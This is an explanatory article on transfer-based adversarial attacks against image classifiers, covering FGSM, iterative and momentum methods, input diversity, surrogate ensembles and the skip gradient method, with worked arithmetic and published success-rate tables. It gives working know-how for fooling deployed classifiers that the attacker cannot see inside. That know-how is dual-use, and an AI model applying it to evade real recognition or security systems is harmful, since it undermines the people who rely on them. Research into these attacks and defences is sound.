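# Changing the backward pass of a surrogate network to make adversarial examples transfer

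## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and the backward pass

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For an image classifier, the alteration is a faint pattern added to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that a fairly large share of the images that fooled one network fooled others, including networks trained with different settings or on a separate set of images. Researchers call this transferability.

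Transferability can let an attacker fool a classifier they cannot see inside. The attacker crafts an adversarial image on their own network, the surrogate model, and then submits it to the hidden network, the victim model. Crafting the image takes two computations on the surrogate. The forward pass turns the image into a prediction. The backward pass starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is, and calculates how the loss would change with each pixel. Since 2020, a family of methods has tried to improve transfer by altering the surrogate's backward pass while leaving its forward pass unchanged. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023) call these attacks structure-based in *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability*.

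### The transfer setting

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights and gradients of the model under attack (the victim), and black-box if they do not. Some black-box attackers query the victim and use the returned scores or labels to adjust the image. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Skip Connections Matter* that this takes many queries, which is slow and may expose the attack. In a transfer attack, as Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) specify in *Defense That Attacks*, the attacker has full access to the surrogate's architecture, parameters and gradients, has no access to the victim's parameters or gradients, and does not query the victim while crafting the image.

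The attacker may still know a good deal about the victim. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker who knows the victim's rough architecture and its training data. Wu and colleagues used surrogates and undefended victims that were all trained on the same training set, from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. An attacker who has to guess a commercial system's training data would probably succeed less often than the published numbers suggest.

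The limit on the alteration is the perturbation budget, written ε. It usually applies to every pixel value separately: if x is the clean image and x′ the altered one, then

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the left-hand side is the largest single change anywhere in the image. Authors write ε on two scales, and it pays to check which. On the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files a common budget is 16; on a 0–1 scale the same budget is 16/255, or about 0.063. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept ε to 16 or less in most of their experiments because people perceive such changes as a little noise, if they perceive them at all. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, use 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 in their main comparisons, which come to 7.65, 12.75 and 25.5 on the 0–255 scale. The largest of these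 is well above the common limit.

An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y, where f(x′) is the label that the victim assigns and y is the true label. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label. The untargeted goal is modest on ImageNet, where, as Kurakin and colleagues note, the mistake may be confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

The attack success rate is the percentage of adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review with a common benchmark, defines it this way, so if 365 of 1,000 altered images receive a wrong label, the rate is 36.5%. This formula also counts images that the victim would have misclassified anyway. A victim that mislabels 20 in every 100 clean images starts at 20% before any attack. Some experimenters avoid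 this by testing only on images that the models classify correctly. Others change the denominator. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), for example, counts only the images that the victim classified correctly before the attack.

### One signed step, or many

The simplest way to use the gradient is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Write L(x, y) for the surrogate's loss on image x with true label y, and ∇ₓL for its gradient, which has one component for each pixel value. Then

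x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

Close to x the loss is roughly linear, so a perturbation η changes it by about g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ, where the g's are the components of the gradient. If no ηᵢ may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when each ηᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ, which is why the attack uses the sign of the gradient. The loss then rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). This rise can be large even when every component is tiny, because there are so many of them. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if the average component has a size of only 0.001, a budget of 16/255 raises the linearised loss by about 9.4. Random noise of the same strength would not raise the linearised loss on average, because the increases and decreases it causes cancel out.

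Real networks are not linear over the whole budget, so Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and within the valid pixel range. They called this the basic iterative method (BIM), though others call it iterative FGSM (I-FGSM). They used a step size of 1 on the 0–255 scale and took whichever was smaller, ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, which gives 20 steps for ε = 16. They warned that neither this method nor FGSM guarantees a misclassification.

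Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update. Mądry and colleagues start each run from a random point within the budget and project onto the set of allowed images, which for a per-pixel limit amounts to the same clipping. Wu and colleagues instead distinguish PGD from BIM by step size. Their BIM divides the budget evenly over its T steps, so that α = ε/T, while PGD may take larger steps and rely on the projection. Papers use these names inconsistently. For example, the PGD of Awad and colleagues starts from the clean image and generally sets α to ε/T, which makes it the same method as I-FGSM.

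An iterative attack fools the surrogate far more often than a single-step attack, but it can transfer less well to other networks. Wang and colleagues compared the single-step FGSM with the iterative I-FGSM, crafting examples on ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with ε = 16/255 and, for I-FGSM, ten steps of 1.6/255. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 with 49.2% of its images and I-FGSM with 99.6%. Against VGG-16, an older design, FGSM succeeded with 54.6% and I-FGSM with only 36.5%; against Inception-v3, the success rates were 32.8% and 17.7%. The usual explanation is that the iterative attack overfits to the surrogate.

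All three attacks use only the sign of each gradient component, which limits what a change to the backward pass can achieve. Doubling the entire gradient has no effect. In a single step, a changed backward pass matters only at pixels where it flips the sign of the gradient. A flip at pixel value i lowers the linearised rise in the surrogate's loss by 2ε|gᵢ|, so the reduction is small where the original component gᵢ is close to zero.

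When an attack takes several steps, the signs accumulate, so the final change at a pixel can fall anywhere between the extremes. With ten steps of 1.6, a value that goes up every time ends 16 higher, while one that goes up seven times and down three ends only 6.4 higher. Each step also starts from the image produced by the previous one. If changing the backward pass flips a sign in the first step, the second image is slightly different, and so is the surrogate's gradient on it. Even pixels whose signs were unaffected at first may therefore get different signs in later steps.

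### The gradient as a product

A network is a chain of layers. The first computes z₁ = f₁(x), the second z₂ = f₂(z₁), and so on up to z_L, from which the loss follows. By the chain rule of calculus the gradient is a product with one factor per layer:

∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂z_L) · (∂f_L/∂z_L₋₁) · … · (∂f₂/∂z₁) · (∂f₁/∂x).

Backpropagation evaluates this product starting from the loss. At each layer, it multiplies the gradient with respect to the layer's output by the layer's derivative, then passes the result to the previous layer. In a real network the factors are matrices, but scalars are enough to show what each kind of layer contributes.

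A convolution computes weighted sums of neighbouring values, and the derivative of a weighted sum with respect to each input is that input's weight. Suppose one output is 2a − b + 3c and the gradient arriving at it is 0.5. Then the gradients passed back to a, b and c are 1.0, −0.5 and 1.5. If an input feeds several outputs, its gradient is the sum of the contributions from each. The convolution's derivative doesn't depend on the values of a, b and c, so it is the same for every image.

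ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its derivative is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. At exactly zero the derivative does not exist, and software normally uses 0. Guo and colleagues write these derivatives as a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. If the inputs are 3, −1 and 0.2 and the arriving gradients are 0.4, 5 and −0.1, then ReLU passes back 0.4, 0 and −0.1, and the largest gradient is lost entirely.

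Max-pooling shrinks its input by keeping only the largest value in each small window. From a window holding 0.9, 1.0, 0.3 and −0.2, it outputs 1.0. In the backward pass, the whole gradient goes to the position that held 1.0 and the other three get nothing, even though a slight change to the image could have made the 0.9 the largest value. This loss of gradient at a ReLU or max-pooling layer is called gradient truncation. Where it happens depends on the image, because the forward pass determines which inputs are positive and which value is largest in each window.

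A residual block, the unit from which ResNets are built, outputs z + f(z). The term f(z) comes from a few ordinary layers, the residual module, and the plain z comes from a skip connection that copies the block's input to its output. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Since z changes one for one with itself, the block contributes

1 + f′(z).

The 1 comes from the skip connection and f′(z) from the residual module, so the gradient still passes through the block even if f′(z) is close to zero.

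Two such blocks in a row contribute a factor of (1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′) = 1 + f₁′ + f₂′ + f₂′f₁′ to the gradient. Each of the four terms is a backpropagation path, a route by which part of the gradient reaches the input. In order, the paths go past both modules, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. Each further block doubles the number of paths, so three blocks give eight. The exact gradient sums all the paths at full weight.

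### Keeping the output, replacing the derivative

The attack formulas take the sign of whatever values the backward pass produces, so they don't require the exact gradient. Deep-learning software lets a programmer change those values without changing the network's prediction.

One device is the stop-gradient. Write stop(u) for an operation that returns u unchanged in the forward pass and counts as a constant, with derivative zero, in the backward pass. If a layer computes a(z) and the attacker would like it to have the derivative of some other function b(z), they replace the layer with

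b(z) + stop(a(z) − b(z)).

The b(z) terms cancel in the forward pass, leaving a(z), but only b(z) has a derivative in the backward pass. Xu and colleagues apply this to residual blocks by writing each block as z + γf(z) + C, where γ is between 0 and 1 and C equals (1 − γ)f(z) but passes no gradient back. The output is still z + f(z), but the derivative becomes 1 + γf′(z).

A scalar example shows how this can reverse the direction of a signed step. Let f(z) = −0.75z² and z = 1, and let the block's output be the loss. The output is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Since f′(1) = −1.5, the exact derivative is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the step moves z down. With γ = 0.5, the output is still 1 − 0.375 − 0.375 = 0.25, but the derivative is 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, so the step moves z up.

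This is the wrong direction for the surrogate. Moving z down to 0.9 raises the loss to 0.2925, and moving it up to 1.1 lowers the loss to 0.1925. The altered number is no longer the slope of the surrogate's loss, so as long as the linear approximation holds, a signed step that follows it cannot raise that loss more than a signed step that follows the exact gradient. An attacker who makes the swap hopes that the altered direction works better on the victim.

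A backward hook has the same effect and doesn't require rewriting the layer. It is a function that the software calls when the gradient reaches a chosen point in the network, and its return value replaces the gradient. In the example, a hook at the output of f would receive the gradient 1 and return 0.5. Multiplying by the module's derivative gives −0.75, and adding the skip connection's 1 gives +0.25, as before.

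## Why gradients from one network fail on another: findings up to 2019

An iterative attack almost always fools the network it was crafted on but often fails on others. In 2020, Wu and colleagues measured this drop by running ten steps of PGD on ResNet-152, with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. The altered images fooled ResNet-152 99.91% of the time. They fooled DenseNet-201, which also has many skip connections, 51.49% of the time, and Inception-ResNet-v2 19.10% of the time. The last figure may include images that the network mislabelled before any attack, because the experimenters selected images that their surrogates classified correctly, and Inception-ResNet-v2 was not one of the surrogates.

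### One step against many

Transfer can fail even between networks with the same architecture. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained two copies of Inception-v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. Of the adversarial images that fooled one copy, 56% also fooled the other when they were made with FGSM, and 46% when they were made with the basic iterative method. A third attack, which steps repeatedly towards the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability, fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time, but only 13% of the images that fooled it also fooled the other copy. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods might overfit to the parameters of one network, but said they had not studied this further.

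Their filter probably exaggerates FGSM's advantage. FGSM fools the surrogate on fewer images, presumably easier ones that the second copy is also more likely to get wrong. When Kurakin and colleagues dropped the filter and counted errors on all 1,000 altered images, the second copy's error rates were 52% for FGSM, 51% for the basic iterative method and 32% for the least-likely-class attack. Their ordinary Inception-v3 mislabelled about 22% of clean images, so the last attack added only about ten points. FGSM still had a clear lead, 28% to 17%, when an error meant that the true label was missing from the network's five best guesses.

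Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether one step transfers better than many. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), FGSM beat I-FGSM on ten of twelve pairs of normally trained surrogates and victims. FGSM also won on all seven normally trained victims in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. But when Wu and colleagues used DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, PGD beat FGSM on all six other networks. Guo and colleagues also found that the iterative attack transferred better on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images.

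Taking more gradient steps can make an attack much more successful on the surrogate without improving its transfer to another network. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, switching from FGSM, which takes one step, to PGD, which takes several, raised the success rate on ResNet-152 by 28 percentage points, while the success rate on Inception-ResNet-v2 fell from 19.90% to 19.10%.

### What overfitting means here

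For a given network and true label, the loss depends only on the image, so it forms a surface over the space of possible images. An iterative attack moves the image up the surrogate's surface in steps. The victim's surface shares some of the surrogate's slopes, but others come from the surrogate's particular weights. A perturbation overfits the surrogate when it relies on slopes that the victim doesn't share.

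This differs from overfitting in training, where a network's weights fit peculiarities of the training images and the network does worse on new ones. In a basic transfer attack, the weights stay fixed and the perturbation is fitted to the surrogate. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares the surrogate to the training data, the adversarial example to the parameters, and the victim to the test data. A perturbation can therefore overfit a surrogate that classifies new photographs very well.

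A made-up example in one dimension shows how this can happen. Let δ be the size of the perturbation along some direction, and suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks. One is narrow, 5 − 5|δ − 10|, and the other is broad, 4 − 0.25|δ + 8|, with the loss equal to zero wherever both formulas are negative. An attacker who looks for the highest loss picks δ = 10, where it is 5. Suppose the victim has the same two peaks, each shifted right by 2. The victim's loss is then 0 at δ = 10, but 3.5 at δ = −8, the top of the surrogate's broad peak.

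The best evidence for the analogy is that techniques which help networks generalise to new data also help perturbations transfer to new networks. The failure of the stronger attacks is weaker evidence, since it doesn't happen everywhere. Dong and colleagues' results rule out the simplest version of the account, that fitting the surrogate too well is itself the problem. They crafted examples on Inception-v3 with and without a momentum term. Both versions fooled Inception-v3 100.0% of the time, but success on Inception-v4 was 48.8% with momentum and 22.8% without. Wang and colleagues also conclude that optimisers which converge faster tend to transfer better, which would be odd if too much optimisation were the problem. Which maximum the attack reaches seems to matter more than how thoroughly it fools the surrogate.

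I-FGSM can reduce the surrogate's accuracy to 0% while hardly changing its internal representation (the values in its hidden layers). *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (2018) links this to poor transfer. On this view, the perturbation changes the surrogate's final decision but disturbs little that another network would also use.

### The linearity hypothesis

None of this explains why adversarial examples transfer at all. Before 2014, the usual guess was that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting in training. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that if this made each network err in its own way, it would not explain why several networks give the same wrong label to the same altered image.

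Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose components such as ReLU partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train. In a linear classifier, the weights determine which direction of perturbation does the most damage, and that direction is the same for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that neural networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Since learning generalises, different training samples yield similar weights, so a perturbation direction that harms one network tends to harm another.

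The linear approximation shows how little the networks need to share. Let g be the surrogate's gradient and h the victim's. An FGSM step computed from g changes the victim's loss by about

ε(h₁ · sign(g₁) + h₂ · sign(g₂) + … + hₙ · sign(gₙ)).

Each pixel value adds ε|hᵢ| to the victim's linearised loss if the two gradients have the same sign there and subtracts it if they don't. In the earlier example of a 224 × 224 image, a step along a network's own gradient raised its linearised loss by about 9.4. Suppose that network is the victim and its gradient components are all equal in size. If the surrogate's signs agree with the victim's at 52% of the values, the loss rises by 4% of that, or 0.38, and at 60% agreement it rises by 1.9. The attack needs only a positive total and a large enough ε. This is consistent with Kurakin and colleagues' finding that doubling ε from 8 to 16 raised the number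 of examples that fooled the surrogate by less than 1% but raised the number that transferred by more than 20%.

To test the hypothesis, Goodfellow and colleagues crafted examples on a deep maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. They then tested the examples on two shallow models: a softmax classifier, which is linear up to its final conversion into probabilities, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds to an input's distance from a stored point. When a shallow model and the maxout network both misclassified an example, the softmax classifier assigned the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. As predicted, the more linear model agreed with the maxout network more often. The RBF network's rate is still well above what random errors would produce. It agreed with the softmax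 classifier at a similar rate, which the experimenters took as a sign that it behaves partly linearly. They acknowledged that linearity doesn't account for every shared mistake.

These models were small, and Guo and colleagues, who tested the idea by removing ReLUs, wrote in 2020 that there was still little empirical evidence for it on large networks. A rival explanation attributes transfer to non-robust features, patterns that help a network classify but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. If different networks learn the same non-robust features, one perturbation can mislead them all. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) presents both explanations and describes a consensus that adversarial examples are highly likely to transfer. That is hard to reconcile with success rates like 19.10%, at least for plain iterative attacks on ImageNet.

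The linearity hypothesis and the overfitting account may both be partly right. The first gradient may capture a broad slope that many networks share, while later steps follow curvature specific to the surrogate. The experiments above are compatible with this explanation but don't test it directly.

### Momentum, random transformations and smoothing

The first remedies kept the iterative attack and tried to make its gradients less dependent on one image passing through one network. Dong and colleagues added momentum, a running total of past gradients, to produce MI-FGSM, or MI for short:

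gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

Here g is the running total, which starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it carries over from one step to the next. Dividing by ‖∇ₓL‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, keeps a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. With μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM.

Suppose μ = 1 and the normalised gradient at one pixel value is 3, −1 and 2 over three steps, in some small unit. The running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so MI moves the value up three times, while I-FGSM moves it up, down and up. With steps of 1.6, the value ends 4.8 higher under MI and 1.6 higher under I-FGSM. A brief reversal in the gradient therefore has less influence under MI, which Dong and colleagues argue helps the attack escape poor local maxima.

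Diverse Input (DI), from 2019, transforms the image at random before computing the gradient. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(H(xₜ; p), y))),

where H applies the transformation with probability p and otherwise leaves the image alone. The transformation resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size. A perturbation that works only when a pattern falls on exactly the right pixels will fail under many of these transformations, so the attack is pushed towards patterns that survive them. Random changes to training images serve the same purpose when people train a classifier.

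Translation invariance (TI), also from 2019, aims for a perturbation that works when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shift would be expensive, so TI computes one gradient and blurs it:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

W is a small grid of weights and ∗ denotes convolution. Shifting an image shifts its gradient in roughly the same way, so blurring the gradient with a (2k + 1) × (2k + 1) grid approximates a weighted sum of the gradients for all shifts of up to k pixels in each direction. For k = 7, this replaces 225 backward passes with one. The blur can also reverse signs. If three neighbouring components are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9, equal weights turn the middle one into 0.2, so that pixel value moves up instead of down.

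Wu and colleagues compared these methods with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.53 | 37.49 | 41.96 | 25.66 | 19.90 |
| PGD | 99.91 | 51.49 | 45.03 | 26.56 | 19.10 |
| TI | 99.73 | 63.77 | 54.59 | 37.97 | 28.90 |
| MI | 99.77 | 75.79 | 65.42 | 50.22 | 41.71 |
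| DI | 99.90 | 77.81 | 74.01 | 53.95 | 43.47 |

MI and DI more than double PGD's success on Inception-ResNet-v2 while barely reducing success on the surrogate. They also seem to correct partly different faults. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, Wu and colleagues fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 with 50.05% of images using MI, 49.00% using DI and 71.05% using both. TI was designed mainly for attacking defended networks and is less reliable against undefended ones. With the same surrogate, its success rate against ResNet-152 was 50.63%, compared with 59.84% for PGD.

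### Several surrogates, or one surrogate disturbed

If the surrogate plays the part of the training data, then an attacker who uses one network is training on a single example. The obvious remedy is to attack several networks at once. Dong and colleagues compared three ways to combine them: averaging the networks' predicted probabilities, averaging their losses, and averaging their logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The third computes

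l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x),

where l_k(x) holds the logits of network k and the weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. The attack then takes the gradient of the ordinary loss on l(x). Dong and colleagues found that averaging logits worked best.

An example with two classes and two networks suggests why attacking the average loss differs from attacking averaged logits. Let the margin be the true class's logit minus the other's. Network A classifies the input correctly, with a margin of 8, and network B already misclassifies it, with a margin of −2. The loss for a margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is about 0.0003 for A and 0.88 for B. An attack on the average loss therefore gives nearly all the weight to B's margin. With averaged logits, the combined margin is 3 and the loss depends equally on both networks' margins, so the attack still pushes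 down A's margin.

Adversarial examples transfer much more often when they are crafted on several surrogates at once. In tests by Wu and colleagues, plain PGD fooled Inception-v3 with 24.38% of images crafted on ResNet-34, 26.56% of those crafted on ResNet-152 and 36.01% of those crafted on DenseNet-201. The rate rose to 65.95% when they attacked all three surrogates together. Wang and colleagues found a similar increase when the target was Swin, a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. MI succeeded with 28.1% of images crafted on ResNet-50 alone and 65.3% of those crafted on four convolutional networks. These comparisons are the clearest support for the overfitting account, because only the number of surrogates changes.

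Training or collecting many networks is expensive, so ghost networks imitate an ensemble by disturbing one surrogate at random. The method applies dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal values to zero, throughout the network, and it also perturbs the skip connections. Each random draw gives a slightly different network, a ghost. If L_k is the loss of ghost k, an attacker can, for example, average over K ghosts and step along

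sign((∇ₓL₁ + ∇ₓL₂ + … + ∇ₓL_K) / K).

But ghost networks share nearly all their weights and are a poor substitute for separate networks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a ghost-network attack fooled the transformer ViT with 18.2% of images, compared with 32.2% for the ordinary four-network ensemble. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of ensembles made from one network mostly to a lack of diversity.

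### Flat maxima, and the account since 2019

Recent work has kept the idea of overfitting and made it more precise by distinguishing sharp maxima of the surrogate's loss from flat ones. The broad peak in the example above survived the shift to the victim because the loss changes slowly around it. One method, Reverse Adversarial Perturbation, looks for such places by solving

max over x′ of [min over n of L(x′ + n, y)],

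where x′ stays within the usual budget and n is a second, smaller perturbation that tries to undo the attack. If n can be as large as 2 in that example, the narrow peak scores 0 and the broad one 3.5, so the attack now prefers the broad one.

Several of the strongest attacks in the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues search for flat maxima. One of them, PGN, penalises large gradients. Its success rate on Inception-v3 was 85.5%, compared with 37.4% for MI, and it fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate with 98.7% of images. Flatness may not explain all of the improvement, since many of these attacks also average gradients over several nearby images at every step, which could help by itself.

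Niu and colleagues argue that adversarial examples need high loss as well as flatness, because a wide, flat region of low loss would carry over to the victim network without changing its prediction. They find that PGN reaches flatter regions partly by accepting lower loss, and attribute this to sampling nearby images in random directions. Their method still draws the distance at random but takes the direction from the sign of the previous sample's gradient, so that the samples tend toward higher loss.

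In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) agree that ordinary attacks overfit "surrogate-specific artifacts", but they give a broader account in which transfer depends jointly on the starting perturbation, the later updates and the surrogate's weights. Their method learns a starting perturbation while temporarily adjusting the surrogate's weights to resist the attack. They report a 26.2% gain in attack success rate across ten ImageNet victim networks. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 to guide the choice of starting perturbation, so part of the gain may come from having a second network.

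As Wu and colleagues pointed out in 2020, MI, DI and TI treat the whole network as a single component. DI changes the image before it enters the network, and MI and TI change the gradient after it comes out. The usual ensembles combine whole networks at their outputs. All of these methods keep the exact value of every factor in the chain-rule product inside each network. Ghost networks change the inside of the network at random, in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, so their predictions can differ from the surrogate's. Wu and colleagues found on ResNet-18 that backpropagation paths through the skip connections gave more transferable examples, so they chose which paths the gradient took and left the surrogate's predictions unchanged.

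## Favouring the gradient that flows through skip connections (2020)

Wu and colleagues began with a small experiment, using BIM on ResNet-18 to craft adversarial examples against VGG-19, which has no skip connections. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. In each of ResNet-18's last three residual blocks, they sent the gradient back through either the skip connection or the residual module. When the gradient skipped the last two residual modules, the success rate on VGG-19 rose from 52.52% to 62.10%. Sending it through all three modules gave the lowest success rate.

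Skipping a module improved the attack even though it discards part of the surrogate's true gradient. But success falls again if the gradient travels through skip connections alone, as Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) point out in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, an extended version of the 2020 paper. The skip gradient method (SGM), which Wu and colleagues built on the ResNet-18 result, therefore keeps every backpropagation path but gives less weight to those that pass through residual modules.

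### Weighting each path by the modules it crosses

Take three residual blocks in a row, numbered from the image towards the loss, and let f₁′, f₂′ and f₃′ be the derivatives of their residual modules. The blocks contribute (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′) to the exact gradient. SGM multiplies the gradient by a decay factor γ, between 0 and 1, whenever it passes through a residual module, so the contribution becomes

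(1 + γf₃′)(1 + γf₂′)(1 + γf₁′).

Multiplying this out gives the eight backpropagation paths:

1 + γ(f₁′ + f₂′ + f₃′) + γ²(f₂′f₁′ + f₃′f₁′ + f₃′f₂′) + γ³f₃′f₂′f₁′.

A path through k residual modules has weight γᵏ. For a network with N blocks, the attack steps along the sign of

(∂L/∂z_N) · (1 + γf_N′) · … · (1 + γf₁′) · (∂z₀/∂x),

where z₀ is the input to the first block and z_N the output of the last. With γ = 1 this is the ordinary gradient. The forward pass stays exact, and the only extra work is one multiplication per module.

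Suppose the three derivatives are f₁′ = 0.8, f₂′ = −1.6 and f₃′ = 0.5. The exact product is 1.8 × (−0.6) × 1.5 = −1.62. With γ = 0.5 it becomes 1.4 × 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.35, so the signed step reverses direction. Grouping the paths by the number of modules they cross shows why.

| Modules crossed | Number of paths | Sum of exact terms | Weight at γ = 0.5 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
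| 1 | 3 | −0.30 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 3 | −1.68 | 0.25 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.64 | 0.125 | −0.08 |
| Total | 8 | −1.62 | | 0.35 |

The longer paths outvote the skip path at full weight and lose to it after the decay.

The reversal here happens at γ = 0.625, where the middle factor, 1 − 1.6γ, crosses zero. With scalars, only a module derivative below −1 can cause a reversal. In a real network the derivatives are matrices, and entries of smaller magnitude can cause one. Suppose a gradient of 0.1 reaches some value through the skip connection while the module contributes −0.4 from a neighbouring value. The exact sum is −0.3, but with γ = 0.2 it is 0.1 − 0.08 = +0.02.

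In a deep network the weights strongly favour short paths. If we ignore the sizes of the derivatives, the weighted average path through N residual blocks crosses Nγ/(1 + γ) of them. For ResNet-152, which has 50 blocks, that is 25 at γ = 1, about 17 at γ = 0.5 and about 8 at γ = 0.2.

Wu and colleagues add that the decay accumulates, so residual gradients shrink more times at lower layers (those nearer the image) than at higher ones. The formula doesn't support this for the gradient that reaches the image. Each module's derivative is multiplied by one γ, so the path through the first module alone has the same weight as the path through the third alone. Four paths cross the first module, with weights γ, γ², γ² and γ³, and the four that cross the third have the same weights. The remark is true only of the gradient partway through the backward pass, which carries at most one factor of γ when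 it leaves the third module and up to three when it leaves the first. SGM therefore gives short paths more weight than long ones, but doesn't give higher layers more weight than lower ones.

The formula also leaves out details of real networks. A standard ResNet applies a ReLU after each addition, and its skip connection contains a small convolution where a block changes the resolution. DenseNets differ more from the formula. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) explain in *ResNet or DenseNet?* that a ResNet uses identity shortcuts, while a DenseNet concatenates the features of several layers. A DenseNet layer therefore places its output f(z) beside its input z instead of adding the two. If the gradient arriving at the copy of z is a and the gradient arriving at f(z) is b, the exact gradient with respect to z is a + f′(z)b. Applying the same decay gives a + γf′(z)b.

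### Results against normally trained victims

The main experiments used five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and three DenseNets with 121 to 201 layers as surrogates. Wu and colleagues picked 5,000 ImageNet validation images at random from those that all eight surrogates classified correctly. They crafted untargeted examples with ε = 16/255, taking ten steps of 2/255, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The table gives success rates on Inception-v3, in per cent, with γ = 0.5 for every surrogate.

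| Surrogate | PGD | SGM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.23 | 28.92 | 5.69 |
| ResNet-34 | 24.38 | 43.43 | 19.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.80 | 36.71 | 13.91 |
| ResNet-101 | 22.98 | 38.38 | 15.40 |
| ResNet-152 | 26.56 | 44.84 | 18.28 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.71 | 57.38 | 26.67 |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.90 | 60.45 | 29.55 |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.01 | 65.48 | 29.47 |

The standard deviations over the five runs are all below one point, so even the small gain on ResNet-18 isn't noise from the random seeds. ResNet-18 has only eight residual blocks, which leaves SGM few paths to reweight, but block count can't fully explain the size of the gain, because ResNet-34, with 16 blocks, gains slightly more than ResNet-152, with 50.

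For the comparison with other attacks, Wu and colleagues kept γ = 0.5 for DenseNets and lowered it to 0.2 for ResNets. SGM alone beat MI and DI on every normally trained victim, though by smaller margins than it beat PGD. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it led DI, the better of the two, by 1.4 points (Inception-v4) to 5.9 points (VGG-19). With DenseNet-201, it led the better attack on each victim by 2.6 to 8.5 points. Tuning may partly explain the smallest leads, since the chosen values of γ were those that worked best on three of the seven victims, while MI and DI used the settings from their original papers.

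Combining SGM with the earlier methods also raises their success rates. The next table gives the rates for adversarial examples crafted on DenseNet-201. SENet-154 is a 154-layer network that rescales its own feature channels.

| Victim | PGD | SGM | MI | MI + SGM | MI + DI | MI + DI + SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 57.61 | 82.66 | 75.09 | 87.10 | 87.16 | 93.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 59.84 | 86.65 | 76.39 | 89.63 | 87.28 | 93.92 |
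| SENet-154 | 39.78 | 72.03 | 64.38 | 81.54 | 79.80 | 89.86 |
| Inception-v3 | 36.01 | 65.48 | 59.62 | 81.50 | 76.68 | 85.72 |
| Inception-v4 | 31.76 | 58.77 | 54.85 | 70.42 | 75.20 | 81.23 |
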